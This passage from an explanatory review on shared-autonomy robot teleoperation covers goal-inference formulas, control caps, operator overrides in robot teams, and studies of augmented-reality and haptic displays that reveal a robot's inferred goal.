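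The formula behind that program helps to explain the struggle. Its confidence in each object was

c = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−d)

where agreement ranges from −1, when the person steers directly away from the object, to 1, when they steer straight at it, and d is the distance to the object. When the hand is almost touching a listed object, c is about 0.4 even if the person is steering directly away. Closeness counted for more than the person's objection, and the object they wanted was close to both of the wrong ones. People could still win because the researchers capped the robot's share of control at 80 per cent.

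A lower cap, such as Fu and colleagues' 10 per cent, makes such conflicts easier for the operator to win but also limits how much help the operator gets. Operators can remove the cause of the conflict by stating the goal directly, as those in Panagopoulos and colleagues' study did by clicking on a map, but they have to notice the misunderstanding and have a free moment to correct it.

Assistance also changes the signals robots learn from. Like Javdani and colleagues, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues guard against this in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) by updating the goal belief only from the person's commands. Methods that infer the goal from a robot's position and heading cannot separate the person's steering from the assistance so easily. In Panagopoulos and colleagues' study, operators drove the robot entirely by hand, so the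 accuracy figures do not reflect this problem.

Even the operator's commands depend on the assistance, because people react to it. Suppose the software pulls robot 1 to the left, towards A, and an operator who wants C steers right to get back on course. If the model doesn't account for the pull and predicts that an operator who wants C will steer up, it assigns "right" a probability of 0.1 under both goals, so the operator's clearest objection leaves the belief unchanged. Another operator might let the robot drift left because resisting is tiring, and the software would treat the lack of resistance as agreement.

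*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), a later account of Javdani and colleagues' method, explicitly assumes that the person does not change their goal or actions in response to assistance. It describes an alternative by Nikolaidis and colleagues that estimates how readily each person adapts, but that method is too hard to compute for continuous movement. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) lists other approaches, including systems that adjust their model of the user as they observe more behaviour.

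In a team, the mission can still fail after the operator corrects one robot. If the operator drags robot 1 back from A and then turns to robot 2, robot 1 may set off for A again, and robot 3 may never have stopped heading there. An override should therefore lower the whole team's belief in the rejected goal, and the robot the operator moved should wait for new evidence before it resumes.

### Showing the operator what the robots believe

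If operators could see the inferred goal, they could correct it before they and the robot began to fight for control. Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, tested this with 27 people who wore augmented-reality headsets and steered a real robot to grasp objects. One group saw no display, another saw a sphere around the object the robot had inferred as the goal, and a third saw both the sphere and the robot's planned path. They measured acceptance of assistance as the percentage of time during each successful grasp that people left the controls alone.

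| Display | Acceptance of assistance | Predictability, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 2.22 |
| Inferred goal | 38.8% | 2.26 |
| Inferred goal and planned path | 58.2% | 3.15 |

Only the combined display differed significantly from no display, for both acceptance (p = 0.010) and predictability (p = 0.031). Showing the robot's goal alone made no significant difference, perhaps because a robot can take a strange-looking route to the right object.

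These results don't show that people trusted the robot appropriately. People should let go of the controls only when the robot has inferred the right goal, and Brooks and Szafir did not compare cases where it had with cases where it hadn't. Their display could also encourage over-trust, because the sphere appeared as soon as a goal's probability passed 50 per cent and did not indicate how certain the robot was. To test for over-trust, researchers would need to include trials in which the display shows a wrong goal that the robot has given a high probability, and measure how quickly people take over.

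Mullen and colleagues' display does convey uncertainty. It draws a path to every likely goal and makes the likelier ones brighter. A wristband also squeezes and vibrates when the robot needs guidance, which it judges by

Σ b(g) [Q_g(s, a_g) − Q_g(s, a_r)]

where b(g) is the belief in goal g, a_g is the best action for that goal, a_r is the action the robot is about to take, and Q_g is the value of an action if the goal is g. The sum is the loss that the robot expects from not knowing the goal.

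Ten people taught a real robot arm while playing a computer game that demanded their attention. With the display and wristband together, they spent less time steering, and the robot learned more per second of steering than with either device alone or with an ordinary screen (p < 0.01). The wristband also improved their game scores. The display alone did not significantly reduce steering time compared with the screen, which suggests that a busy operator needs a prompt in addition to a visual display.

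However, the wristband alert depends on the same belief that may be wrong. It works when that belief is uncertain but fails when it is confidently wrong. In the search example, a team about to go to A after the turn has an expected loss of 1.27 points, which would trigger an alert set at 1 point. If q is wrongly set to 0.9, the calculated loss is only 0.26 points and the alert does not go off.

Robots can also reveal their belief through movement. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), an arm moves clearly towards the object it infers the person wants, so that the person can adjust their steering without a separate display. A search robot could take an early, obvious turn towards A, but this would only help an operator who was watching that robot. A map of the team's belief would be easier to check at a glance. It should also list the signals behind each probability, because an operator who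 saw "A, 99.7 per cent" beside a single turn of the joystick would have good reason to step in.
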